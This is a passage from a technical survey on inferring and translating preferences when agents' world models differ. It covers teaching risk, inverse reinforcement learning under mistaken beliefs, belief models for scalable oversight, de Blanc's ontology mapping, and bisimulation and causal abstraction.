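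Each state $s$ has a feature vector $\phi(s)$, and its reward is the weighted sum $\langle w^*, \phi(s)\rangle$, where the weight vector $w^*$ has norm 1. The learner sees only $A^L\phi(s)$. Haug and colleagues call the matrix $A^L$ the learner's worldview, and in the simplest case it leaves out some of the features.

In one example, five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, before scaling, and the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The teacher demonstrates the best policy, going right and then moving back and forth between the last two cells. Going left and moving between the first two cells visits the middle cell equally often, so the learner can't tell the two policies apart and may learn the worst policy. To limit the damage, the teacher should demonstrate a less rewarding policy, moving between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner might still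 confuse this with moving between the middle cell and the one to its left, but that mistake would lose less reward.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the teaching risk:

$$\rho(A^L; w^*) = \max_{A^L v = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} \langle w^*, v\rangle.$$

The vector $v$ is a change in the features that is invisible to the learner, so the teaching risk is the largest effect that an invisible change of a given size can have on the reward. It ranges from 0, when nothing invisible affects the reward, to 1, when everything that affects the reward is invisible. In the five-cell example it is 1, because the only cell the learner recognises contributes nothing to the reward. The risk would fall to 0.77 if the learner could also recognise the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it could recognise the leftmost cell as well.

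Suppose the learner imitates the teacher so well that the feature totals it can see match to within $\varepsilon$. The difference between their true rewards is then less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A^L)} + \rho(A^L; w^*) \cdot \operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi).$$

Here $\sigma(A^L)$ measures how much the worldview can shrink differences the learner does see, and $\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi)$ is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. Good imitation makes the first term small but does not affect the second.

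Haug and colleagues tested this on 20-by-20 grids with 100 features, giving learners random worldviews. Performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high, so the bound is loose in typical cases. In another set of 100 experiments, the teacher could add features to the learner's worldview one at a time. Choosing the feature that reduced the risk most worked clearly better than choosing at random, and almost as well as a much slower method in which the teacher simulated the learner with each possible feature.

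The teacher can do this because she knows both $w^*$ and the learner's worldview. An observer trying to find out what someone wants doesn't know $w^*$, so it can't calculate its own teaching risk. The walker can't tell from his own model that the kind of rain matters to the gardener.

### When the agent is mistaken about the world

An observer can also infer a preference that the agent doesn't have by assuming that the agent knows what the observer knows. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a local bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by going through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

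Rane and colleagues turned this into a maze with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks. Some blocks have notches that people can walk through, but not everyone notices them. A standard program infers only the reward $R$ from a path $\zeta$, and assumes that the walker planned with the true transition function $T$. Rane and colleagues' program also infers the simplified version of the maze, $\tilde T$, that the walker had in mind:

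$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T).$$

The hardest case was a simulated walker who preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the notches. She thought she could reach the pink goal in only one of three mazes, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard program inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. The joint program correctly inferred that she preferred pink, because she went there in the one maze where she thought she could.

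Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent correctly judged that the walker preferred pink, and in the other three cases at least 98 per cent chose the right goal. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint program's and 0.76 with the standard program's, though four cases are very few for a correlation. The instructions told participants that walkers might miss the notches and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. So the experiment shows that people can allow for someone else's mistaken picture of a maze when they know what kind of mistake to look for, but not how often they do this without a hint.

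Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on the cost of ignoring the walker's picture of the maze. The difference in true reward between the policies learned with and without it is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_{s,a}\,\bigl\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)\bigr\|_1,$$

where $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward and the last factor measures the greatest disagreement about the result of an action. This is useful when the two models nearly agree, but it tells us little about Alice. If she is sure that a door won't open and it certainly will, the last factor is 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the limit is 180. No two policies can differ by more than 20 in that setting anyway.

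In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had earlier tried to learn a person's mistaken beliefs in settings with many more possibilities. They first observed the person attempting tasks whose goals they already knew. They then looked for a transition function under which the person's actions would have been sensible, and used it to infer the person's goals in new tasks.

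One known task isn't enough to work out a person's beliefs, because anything she does makes sense if she believes it leads straight to the goal. With several tasks, the same beliefs have to explain her behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that a person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth, which helped when they were.

In a simulated grid world, a standard program that assumed the user knew the true dynamics failed to learn her rewards, while the two-stage method succeeded. A program that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as we might expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The joint program for the mazes avoided this problem because there were only a few possibilities. The walker had one of two goals and either noticed the notches or didn't.

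Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they were underestimating gravity, and the transition function that best explained their actions described a slower game. The researchers used this function to infer where a player expected each action to take the craft, and had the computer take the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. With this help, the players landed successfully much more often. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

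The help clearly worked, but the experiment is weaker evidence about what the players believed. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions might play as though the game were slower than it is. Or, as Reddy and colleagues mention, people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The fitted models were also small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks, and they adjusted only how the world changes, while the players and the observer still had the same set of states.

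### How small an error is small enough?

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an observer whose transition function is nearly right is not, in general, guaranteed to infer rewards that are nearly right. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if they are mostly unrelated. If the observer's transition function differs at all from the one the agent used, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so the observer is guaranteed nothing better than what we would expect from a guess.

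Even such a small error can matter. Suppose a gambler bets £1,000 on heads at even odds because he thinks the coin has a 51 per cent chance of landing heads, which makes the bet worth £20 to him. An observer who thinks the coin is fair will calculate that the bet is worth nothing, and may conclude that he enjoys betting enough to value it at £20. If he bets £1 million, the same disagreement of one percentage point makes him seem to value that enjoyment at £20,000. The observer might then offer him a bet on tails, which he would hate because he thinks tails is less likely.

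Skalse and Abate's proof uses the same trick. It adds a large reward to one possible result of an action and subtracts a large reward from another, so that the changes cancel out under one transition function. Under a slightly different transition function they don't quite cancel, and larger rewards can make the remainder as large as we like.

Skalse and Abate proved an earlier version of this result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but that analysis treated reward functions only as equivalent or not, so it couldn't separate small errors from large ones. In the 2024 paper, they find that a wrong discount factor is as dangerous as a wrong transition function. However, an observer who uses the choice rule above can misjudge how random the agent's choices are by any amount and still infer the right ranking of policies.

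These are worst-case results, since one pair of reward functions is enough of a counterexample to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might do better by considering only some reward functions. If we know that the gambler cares only about money, we can conclude from his bet that he thinks the coin favours heads. But if we exclude his actual reward function, we are bound to infer the wrong one.

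### Changing the situation, or asking

Another remedy is to watch the agent in more than one setting. If the gambler turns down a bet on a coin he knows is fair, we can stop attributing his behaviour to a love of betting. Skalse and Abate note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier work had reduced ambiguity about rewards by combining several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of how to infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour, cites a proof that an inferred reward can carry over to a new environment even if the data don't determine it completely. The proof requires the environments in the data to differ enough that their transition matrices are linearly independent.

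*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results showing that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to infer a transferable reward. Because demonstrations are hard to collect, the paper has the learner choose which dynamics to see the expert in, and gives guarantees on how many demonstrations it will need. This works best when the expert understands each new setting. Alice would be a poor subject because she might also fail to notice if we unlocked a different building.

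*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals more directly with things a person hasn't noticed. A standard robot treats a demonstration as equally good evidence about every feature of a task. If someone teaching it to carry a cup pays no attention to the cup's distance from a laptop, the robot may infer that the distance doesn't matter to them. The paper's method instead gives each feature its own number for how carefully the person attended to it. When a feature seems neglected, the robot asks for another demonstration with that feature in mind. It then treats this new demonstration as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others.

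With this method, the robot could avoid inventing a preference about apple colours by asking the picker to pay attention to colour. But an observer can only ask about features already on its own list, so the method would not lead the walker to ask about drizzle.

### Learning from an evaluator who is mistaken

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) considers people who evaluate an AI system's work rather than act themselves. If the work is too complex for them to follow, they may misunderstand it and give misleading scores. Lang and Forré propose interpreting the scores using a model of what the evaluators believed.

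Their human belief model starts with the evaluator's ontology, which is a set of features she cares about. Her reward $R$ gives a value to each feature. A table $\Lambda$ lists how much of each feature every possible run of the AI system really contains, and another table, $E$, lists how much of each feature she believes is there after seeing what she can see. This gives two sets of values for the runs:

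$$G = \Lambda R, \qquad \tilde G = E R.$$

We learn $\tilde G$ from her scores, whereas $G$ is how good the runs really are by her own standards. The belief model consists of the two tables and the set of rewards we think she might have.

Suppose an evaluator cares whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. She looks at three working programs. One is short and obviously safe. The other two are long. Only one of them has a hole, but she can't tell them apart and gives each a 20 per cent chance of having one. She scores the short program 10 and the long ones 8 each.

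If we take her scores at face value, the two long programs are equally good. She was unsure about both and never found the hole, but if we know what she believed, we can work out that a working program is worth 10 to her and that a 20 per cent chance of a hole lowers her score by 2. A definite hole would therefore lower it by 10, so by her standards the safe long program is worth 10 and the unsafe one is worth 0.

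Lang and Forré show when this kind of recovery is possible. Two rewards $R$ and $R'$ fit the scores equally well if $E(R - R') = 0$, and they give every run the same true value if $\Lambda(R - R') = 0$. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the first equation implies the second for all the rewards we consider possible. The scores then determine the true values. If the model is incomplete, some ambiguity remains however many scores we collect. For example, an evaluator who never considers security holes would give all three programs 10, whether she would be horrified by a hole or wouldn't mind one.

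In practice, nobody will have an exact table of an evaluator's beliefs, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute is good enough. The substitute can have its own features, with its own tables $\hat\Lambda$ and $\hat E$. It covers the original model if, for every reward $R$ the evaluator might have, there is some reward $\hat R$ in the substitute's terms with

$$\hat\Lambda \hat R = \Lambda R \quad\text{and}\quad \hat E \hat R = E R.$$

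If the substitute covers the evaluator's model and is complete, it gives the right answer, so we don't have to find her actual ontology. Because the substitute covers her model, some reward in it fits her scores and yields the true values. Any other reward that fits the scores must yield the same values, because the substitute is complete.

Covering amounts to having a suitable translation from the evaluator's features to the substitute's. Suppose the substitute has no feature for security holes in general, but has one for memory errors and another for missing password checks. We can translate the evaluator's dislike of holes by giving both features the same negative value. The translation has to match both what the programs contain and what she believes about them. If she thinks a long program has a 20 per cent chance of a hole, the substitute might represent this as a 15 per cent chance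 of a memory error and a 5 per cent chance of a missing check.

A richer set of features is more likely to cover the evaluator's model but less likely to be complete. In this example, adding 1 to the value of a memory error and subtracting 3 from the value of a missing check leaves her scores unchanged, since $0.15 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 3 = 0$. But these adjustments change the value of any program that really has a memory error. We can remove the ambiguity by assuming that she dislikes both kinds of hole equally, or by finding programs for which the ratio between her two suspicions is different.

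As a first step towards practical use, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model adapted to mimic the evaluator's beliefs. That seems plausible for a model that has learned a lot about how people think, but the mathematics can't establish that its representations cover those of a real evaluator. The approach also depends on values adding up across features and on our knowing what each run really contains, and finding that out from an AI system may be the harder task.

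### An agent that observes itself

Armstrong has suggested that an agent in an ontological crisis could use inverse reinforcement learning on itself. In his example, a diamond-maximising agent believes something like ancient Greek science and collects shiny crystals. It then learns quantum physics and no longer knows what a diamond is. It could look for a utility function, defined in the quantum world, that would explain its past behaviour. This should at least make it behave similarly in similar circumstances, although quantum physics would also give it many new options.

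A commenter objected that this moves the difficulty into the model of behaviour. Suppose the agent also used to collect clear quartz and throw away rough diamonds. In its new model, quartz contains no carbon, so the agent might have wanted shiny stones all along, or it might have wanted diamonds and been bad at recognising them. If it wanted diamonds, random error doesn't explain why it was wrong about nearly every piece of quartz. The model of behaviour also has to include how the agent used to classify stones and how those classes relate to its goals in the new model.

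Armstrong replied that he hoped to gain at least some extension of the old preferences beyond a direct translation into the old ontology. Unlike an outside observer, the agent may have kept a copy of its old model, so it wouldn't have to guess what it used to believe. But if it has both models, it could also try to match their states directly, without using its past behaviour.

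## Carrying a utility function from one model to another

An agent that has kept its old model alongside the new one can take each new state, find the old state that describes the same situation, and give the new state the old one's value. Let $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ be the agent's utility function on its old states, and let the translation map $\phi: O_1 \to O_0$ assign an old state to every new one. Then

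$$U \circ \phi : O_1 \to \mathbb{R},$$

which means "apply $\phi$, then $U$", is a utility function on the new states. De Blanc builds his method on this composition. The composition itself is trivial, and nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing $\phi$.

### Why the map runs backwards

Carrying preferences from the old model to the new one requires a map in the opposite direction, from new states to old ones, because $U$ can evaluate only old states.

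Suppose the walker, who used to think only of rain, adopts the gardener's distinction between drizzle and downpours. If a rainy day was worth 2 to him and $\phi$ sends both new states to "rain", then drizzle and downpours are each worth 2. A map from old states to new ones would have to send "rain" to just one of them, say drizzle, leaving downpours without an assigned value. Such a map also causes a problem if the gardener simplifies her model to match the walker's, because it sends both drizzle and downpours to "rain", which then gets two conflicting values.

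A backward map has its own problem in the gardener's case, since "rain" has no single match among her old states. De Blanc therefore lets $\phi$ be stochastic. It becomes a table with a column for each new state and a row for each old one, in which $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$. The translated utility is the average

$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}.$$

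This formula treats a new state as a lottery over old ones. That is a natural choice for an agent that maximises expected utility, although a real lottery is eventually resolved, and carbon-14 will never turn out to have been ordinary carbon. The resulting preferences don't depend on the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale. Each column of $\phi$ adds up to 1, so replacing $U$ with $aU + b$ turns $U \circ \phi$ into $a(U \circ \phi) + b$, which represents the same preferences.

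### Fitting the map to two models

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, the transition matrix $T^x$ has one column per current state, which lists the probabilities of the next states. Each column of the output matrix $A$ lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in one state. The old and new models may have different numbers of states, but they must share the same actions and sensor readings.

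De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of their states, $\phi$ should be an isomorphism, which pairs each state with its counterpart. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should nearly be an isomorphism. This last requirement matters most, and de Blanc justifies it by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. That is plausible for a small correction to a good model, but a bad model might predict the agent's sensors fairly well without resembling reality in any other way.

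An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc also looks for a map $\psi: O_0 \to O_1$. (He writes it $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.) With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the result of action $x$ in the new model, we translate the current state into the old model with $\phi$, apply $x$ there, and translate the result back with $\psi$. So $\psi T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and likewise $\phi T_1^x \psi$ should be close to $T_0^x$. The models should also predict the same sensor readings, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\psi$ to $A_0$.

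De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, this is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if $q$ rules out something that can happen according to $p$. Writing $D$ for the sum of these divergences over the columns of two matrices, we choose $\phi$ and $\psi$ to minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi).$$

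The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in both output terms, so computing them would mean multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The formula here follows the description in his text instead.

In practice, de Blanc imagines that the programmer would also specify a family of other models that the agent might come to believe. The procedure would then translate the utility function into each of them before the agent started running.

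### From four places to five

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can sense whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end, and then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

His program started from random maps and improved them by hill-climbing, making small changes and keeping those that lowered the total. It found several local optima. In the best result of ten runs, $\phi$ matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the second of the five new places with the old second place, and the fourth with the old third. It matches the middle place with the old second place with probability 0.503 and with the old third place with probability 0.496. Since the corridor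 looks the same if we reflect it and swap the two actions, we would expect both probabilities to be exactly one half. The small difference is presumably an artifact of the search.

The old goal gives the four places utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying this row by $\phi$ gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. De Blanc notes that this agrees with intuition. The case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end, and its utilities are the same numbers as the row of $A_0$ for that sensor reading. Any map that makes $A_0\phi$ equal to $A_1$ must therefore carry the goal over exactly, however it maps the middle of the corridor. An agent that cared only about its sensor readings would have kept this goal without translation.

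An agent that wants to stand in the second place has a goal that its sensors can't confirm directly. Its utilities of 0, 1, 0 and 0 become 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0 in the new model. The agent will still head for the second place, but it now regards the middle place as about half as good, although it used to care only about the second.

Whether this is right depends on what the goal was. In the old corridor, the second place was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new one, the second place is still one step from the left end, but the third is now the one two steps from the right end. If the agent wanted to be two steps from a fire exit on the right, it should go to the third place, and the translated goal sends it to the wrong one. The utility function doesn't record why the second place was good, so the procedure can't take the reason into account.

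The two models also simulate each other less well than this matching suggests. Suppose the agent is in the third of the five places and moves right, which takes it to the fourth. If we predict this using the old model, the third place becomes the old second or third, and the move leads to the old third or fourth. Translating back then gives the fourth place a probability of only about 0.36, while the right end of the corridor is the most likely prediction, at about 0.50. De Blanc's observation that translating there and back nearly recovers the initial information is fair for the four-place corridor, where every place returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but not for the middle of the five-place corridor, where that probability is only 0.276.

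De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He leaves it to others to handle continuous models and models whose time steps have different lengths.

### Identical rooms in a ring

The translation relies on being able to tell the corridor's two ends apart. Suppose instead that an agent lives in a ring of four identical rooms. It can step clockwise or anticlockwise, and its sensors register the same thing everywhere. It wants to be in room 1. It then replaces its model with another that also has four identical rooms in a ring, named *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

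Pairing 1 with *a*, 2 with *b* and so on around the ring makes every term in de Blanc's formula zero. So does pairing 1 with *b*, 2 with *c* and so on, because rotating the ring, stepping clockwise and rotating it back is the same as stepping clockwise. The same is true of all four rotations, so hill-climbing would pick one according to where it started, and the agent would end up wanting to stand in an arbitrary room. If we average the four translations instead, every room is worth 1/4 and the agent no longer prefers any room to the others.

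De Blanc's first two requirements therefore conflict. The structure of the models is supposed to determine $\phi$, and $\phi$ is supposed to be an isomorphism whenever one exists, but here there are four isomorphisms and nothing in the structure to choose between them.

*SMDP Homomorphisms* describes such cases using automorphisms, which are isomorphisms from a model to itself and can relabel actions as well as states. For example, in a square grid with the goal in the north-east corner, we can reflect the grid across the diagonal through that corner if we also swap north with east and south with west. The ring has four reflections that swap clockwise with anticlockwise. De Blanc's fixed action labels exclude these reflections but not the rotations, which need no relabelling. Ravindran and Barto also require an automorphism to preserve rewards, so a reward for standing in room 1 would rule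 out every rotation except the one that leaves the ring unchanged. This requirement doesn't help here, because only the old model has the reward and our task is to carry it over to the new one.

The agent's beliefs about which state it is in can help carry its utility function from one model to another. Jessica Taylor's post *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* describes ontologies as a variant of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard definition of a POMDP as a set of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, observations and observation probabilities. De Blanc's models are much like POMDPs without the rewards. Taylor also leaves out the rewards, but she defines utility over entire histories of states and adds a probability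 distribution over the world's initial state.

Suppose the agent knows that it started in room 1, and that the new model places the start in room *c*. A translation that preserves the starting room must pair 1 with *c*, and the agent's moves then determine the other pairs. An agent with no idea where it started can't pair the rooms this way, but it could never have acted on its goal anyway, since it would have thought its chance of being in room 1 was 1/4 whatever it did.

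An agent that loses its goal cannot always recover it from experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent perceives its reward and can learn which states produce it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a forum post, considers POMDPs in which the reward depends on the hidden state and may not show up in the observations. It finds that this setting is unlearnable in general, even under assumptions that rule out traps, so an agent with this kind of goal has to carry it over to the new model.

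### Warm rooms

Going from a fine model to a coarse one requires beliefs of another sort. Suppose an agent's model distinguishes a warm room with clean air, which is worth 10, from a warm room full of carbon monoxide, which is worth −90. We want to translate its utilities into a model that contains only "warm room", perhaps because the agent has to save computation or because a second agent has never heard of carbon monoxide. If $q$ is the probability that a warm room contains the gas, "warm room" is worth

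$$10(1-q) - 90q = 10 - 100q.$$

The expected utility of a warm room is 9 if the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of clean air, and −10 if they are 80 to 20. The two utilities are the same in both cases, so someone who knows them but not the odds can't tell whether warm rooms are good or bad. For POMDPs, Castro and colleagues likewise average the rewards in the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities, to get the reward in a belief state (a probability distribution over hidden states).

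The odds can also depend on what the agent does. Suppose it can warm the room with a radiator, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of carbon monoxide, or with a charcoal burner, which leaves a 20 per cent chance. An agent that has always used the radiator may reasonably settle on 9 as the value of a warm room. If it then plans with only the coarse model, it will assign the same value to a room warmed by charcoal. If charcoal is slightly cheaper, the agent will burn it, even though the expected value of doing so is −10.

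De Blanc's procedure also produces a single value for "warm room", and the value fits neither heater. Suppose both models also contain a cold room, and either heater makes the room warm whatever state it was in before. The sensors register only temperature, so they give no evidence about $q$. The terms that compare the old transitions with their reconstruction determine $q$, but they count each action once, however often the agent takes it. The best fit is therefore the plain average of 1 and 20 per cent, or 10.5 per cent, which makes a warm room worth −0.5. If a cold room is worth 0, the agent will prefer to leave the room cold, even though a room warmed by the radiator is worth 9.

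We could fix this by giving the coarse model two states, one for rooms warmed by each heater, with values of 9 and −10. This works as long as nothing else affects the odds of carbon monoxide. An open window or a blocked flue would require more states, and eventually it would be simpler to add carbon monoxide to the model.

### When nothing is lost

Ravindran and Barto give conditions under which a coarse model preserves everything that matters for choosing actions. They begin with Markov decision processes, or MDPs, in which the agent can see the current state. Let $f$ send each fine state to a coarse one, and let $g_s$ send each action available in state $s$ to an action in the coarse model. Together they form a homomorphism if, for all states and actions,

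$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), f(s')) = \sum_{s'':\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s,a,s''), \qquad R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a).$$

The first condition is that, once we match up the actions, taking an action from any fine state in a group gives the same total probability of reaching a given group. The second is that the fine and coarse rewards agree.

The second condition is $U \circ \phi$ again, with $f$ as the map and rewards in place of utilities. If the old model is the coarse one, we can satisfy this condition by defining the new rewards as the old ones composed with $f$. We then only have to check the condition on transitions against the facts. If it holds, the optimal values agree, and an optimal policy for the coarse model stays optimal when we copy it to the fine one. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) attributes both results to earlier work by Ravindran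 and Barto and reports a later proof that the values of all policies agree, including suboptimal ones.

Suppose the walker learns to tell drizzle from downpours. He finds that the two are equally likely after a dry day, equally likely after a wet day, and equally likely to clear up by the next day. If he gives both the value he gave to rain, his old rule for when to take an umbrella is still the best one, so he can keep using his old model to make that decision.

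When the old model is the fine one, the condition on rewards restricts which states a homomorphism can merge. It can't merge warm rooms with clean air and warm rooms with carbon monoxide, for example, because their utilities differ. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that takes any division of the states into groups and finds its coarsest refinement that respects the transitions. If we start by separating states with different utilities, the result is the simplest grouping that respects the transitions and preserves the utilities.

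The conditions are very strict, as Ravindran and Barto admit, and often the only model that meets them is no simpler than the original. In one of their examples, an agent has to collect an object from each of five similar rooms and then reach the central corridor. No smaller model preserves the whole problem, because the agent has to keep track of which objects it has. But collecting the object and leaving is essentially the same problem in every room, so one small model can represent all five. Similarly, a translation might be exact for part of a goal even when no exact translation exists for the whole goal.

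### The goal decides which states are the same

Researchers use a related idea, bisimulation, to decide when two states of one model are equivalent. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define two states as bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. They point out that if all states have the same reward, all of them are bisimilar.

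The ring of four rooms behaves this way. Before we add a goal, all four rooms are bisimilar, and we could replace them with a single state. If we reward the agent for standing in room 1, no two rooms are bisimilar any more. Room 1 differs from the others because it has the reward. The other three differ from each other because a clockwise step leads to room 1 from one of its neighbours, an anticlockwise step leads there from the other, and neither step leads there from the room opposite.

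This is a problem for finding $\phi$ before composing it with $U$. A procedure that uses only transitions and sensor readings may merge states that the goal distinguishes. Castro and colleagues call two belief states trajectory equivalent if they give the same probability to every sequence of rewards and observations, whatever the agent does. Without rewards in this definition, a warm room with carbon monoxide could be equivalent to one with clean air, as long as the gas never affects anything the agent observes.

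Castro and colleagues compare belief states within a single POMDP. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) extends belief bisimulation to two different POMDPs, which is the version we need for two agents or for one agent before and after it changes its model.

### Two routes to the same result

Causal models give a third account of when a coarse description is faithful. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider a fine model $M_L$ and a coarse model $M_H$, each with variables, equations that connect them and a list of permitted interventions. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values. Let $\tau$ translate fine states into coarse ones, $\omega$ translate interventions, and $\tau_U$ translate background circumstances $u$. The coarse model is an abstraction of the fine one only if

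$$\tau\bigl(M_L(u, i)\bigr) = M_H\bigl(\tau_U(u), \omega(i)\bigr)$$

for all circumstances and permitted interventions $i$. In other words, we get the same result if we intervene in the fine model and then translate as we do if we translate first and then intervene in the coarse model.

In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters fall into three groups, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The fine model contains every vote, while the coarse model contains only the total for each group and the winner. Intervening on the advertisements gives the same coarse result in either model. But it isn't clear what in the coarse model would correspond to making voter 3 vote for the proposition, so they don't permit that intervention. An agent that bribes individual voters would need the fine model.

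Beckers and Halpern require the equation to hold in *all* circumstances in response to an earlier definition by Rubenstein and colleagues, which compares the models only under chosen probability distributions over circumstances. They take two unrelated models, give a single circumstance in each a probability of 1, and permit no intervention except leaving things alone. Under the earlier definition, each model is then an exact transformation of the other. An agent could make a similar mistake by testing a translation only in the situations it expects to meet, and the translated utilities could be nonsense everywhere else.

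The permitted interventions matter just as much. Suppose a fine model describes an object's velocity, height and mass, and a coarse one describes only its kinetic and potential energy, $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$ and $9.81mh$. If all three fine variables are 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81. Setting the mass to 2 in the fine model doubles both. But the mass alone doesn't determine either energy, so the definition pairs this intervention with doing nothing in the coarse model, which leaves the energies at 0.5 and 9.81 instead of doubling them. Beckers and Halpern recover a useful abstraction by permitting only interventions that set all three fine variables at once.

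An exact causal abstraction can still fail to preserve preferences. Suppose the coarse model of the heated room contains only the temperature, and carbon monoxide has no effect on temperature. Turning on the radiator and lighting the charcoal both translate into "warm the room". The abstraction is exact because intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. But it maps outcomes with utilities 10 and −90 to the same coarse state. To preserve preferences, we have to add the condition that $\tau$ never merges states with different utilities.

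If the coarse model also contains the occupant's health, the causal test does detect the problem, because "warm the room" no longer has a definite effect. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, discuss an earlier climate study that faced this difficulty. The researchers tried to summarise thousands of possible wind patterns over the Pacific in one coarse variable and sea temperatures in another, which could represent El Niño, a warm-water phenomenon. They required a change in the coarse wind variable to have a well-defined effect on the coarse temperature variable, whichever detailed wind pattern produced it. They found a model that was informative but only approximately right, which Beckers and colleagues consider normal in science.

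### How much a small mismatch costs

Exact conditions are also fragile. If one radiator has a 1 per cent chance of producing carbon monoxide and another has a 1.1 per cent chance, rooms heated by them are not bisimilar, though hardly anyone would care about the difference. Since real probabilities are usually estimates, Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance between states:

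$$d(s,t) = \max_a \bigl( c_R\,|R(s,a) - R(t,a)| + c_T\, K_d(P(s,a), P(t,a)) \bigr).$$

The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ are positive and sum to at most 1. Turning one distribution over next states into the other requires moving probability between states, and $K_d$ is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance it moves. Because $d$ appears on both sides of the formula, one starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

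Ferns and colleagues prove that $|V^*(s) - V^*(t)| \le d(s,t)/c_R$, where $V^*$ is the best total discounted reward the agent can expect and the discount factor $\gamma$ is no larger than $c_T$. In the radiator example, suppose a room with clean air gives a reward of 1 at every step, a room with carbon monoxide gives 0, and neither ever changes. With $\gamma = c_T = 0.9$ and $c_R = 0.1$, the distance between these rooms is 1. Two rooms in which the different radiators have just come on are then 0.9 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0009 apart, so their values differ by at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 10. Merging them is therefore safe for almost any purpose, whereas merging the clean room with the poisoned one could reduce the agent's total reward by the full 10.

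The distance treats actions with different names as different, so it misses symmetries like the reflected grid. Jonathan Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) define a distance that can match similar actions with different names. It is zero exactly when a homomorphism could merge the states, and it gives a tighter bound on their difference in value. Ravindran and Barto's *Approximate Homomorphisms* considers groupings that don't meet the exact conditions. Those conditions may also be stronger than necessary. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires linear dependence instead of exactly equal transition probabilities, and gives a necessary and sufficient test for whether a suitable mapping exists.

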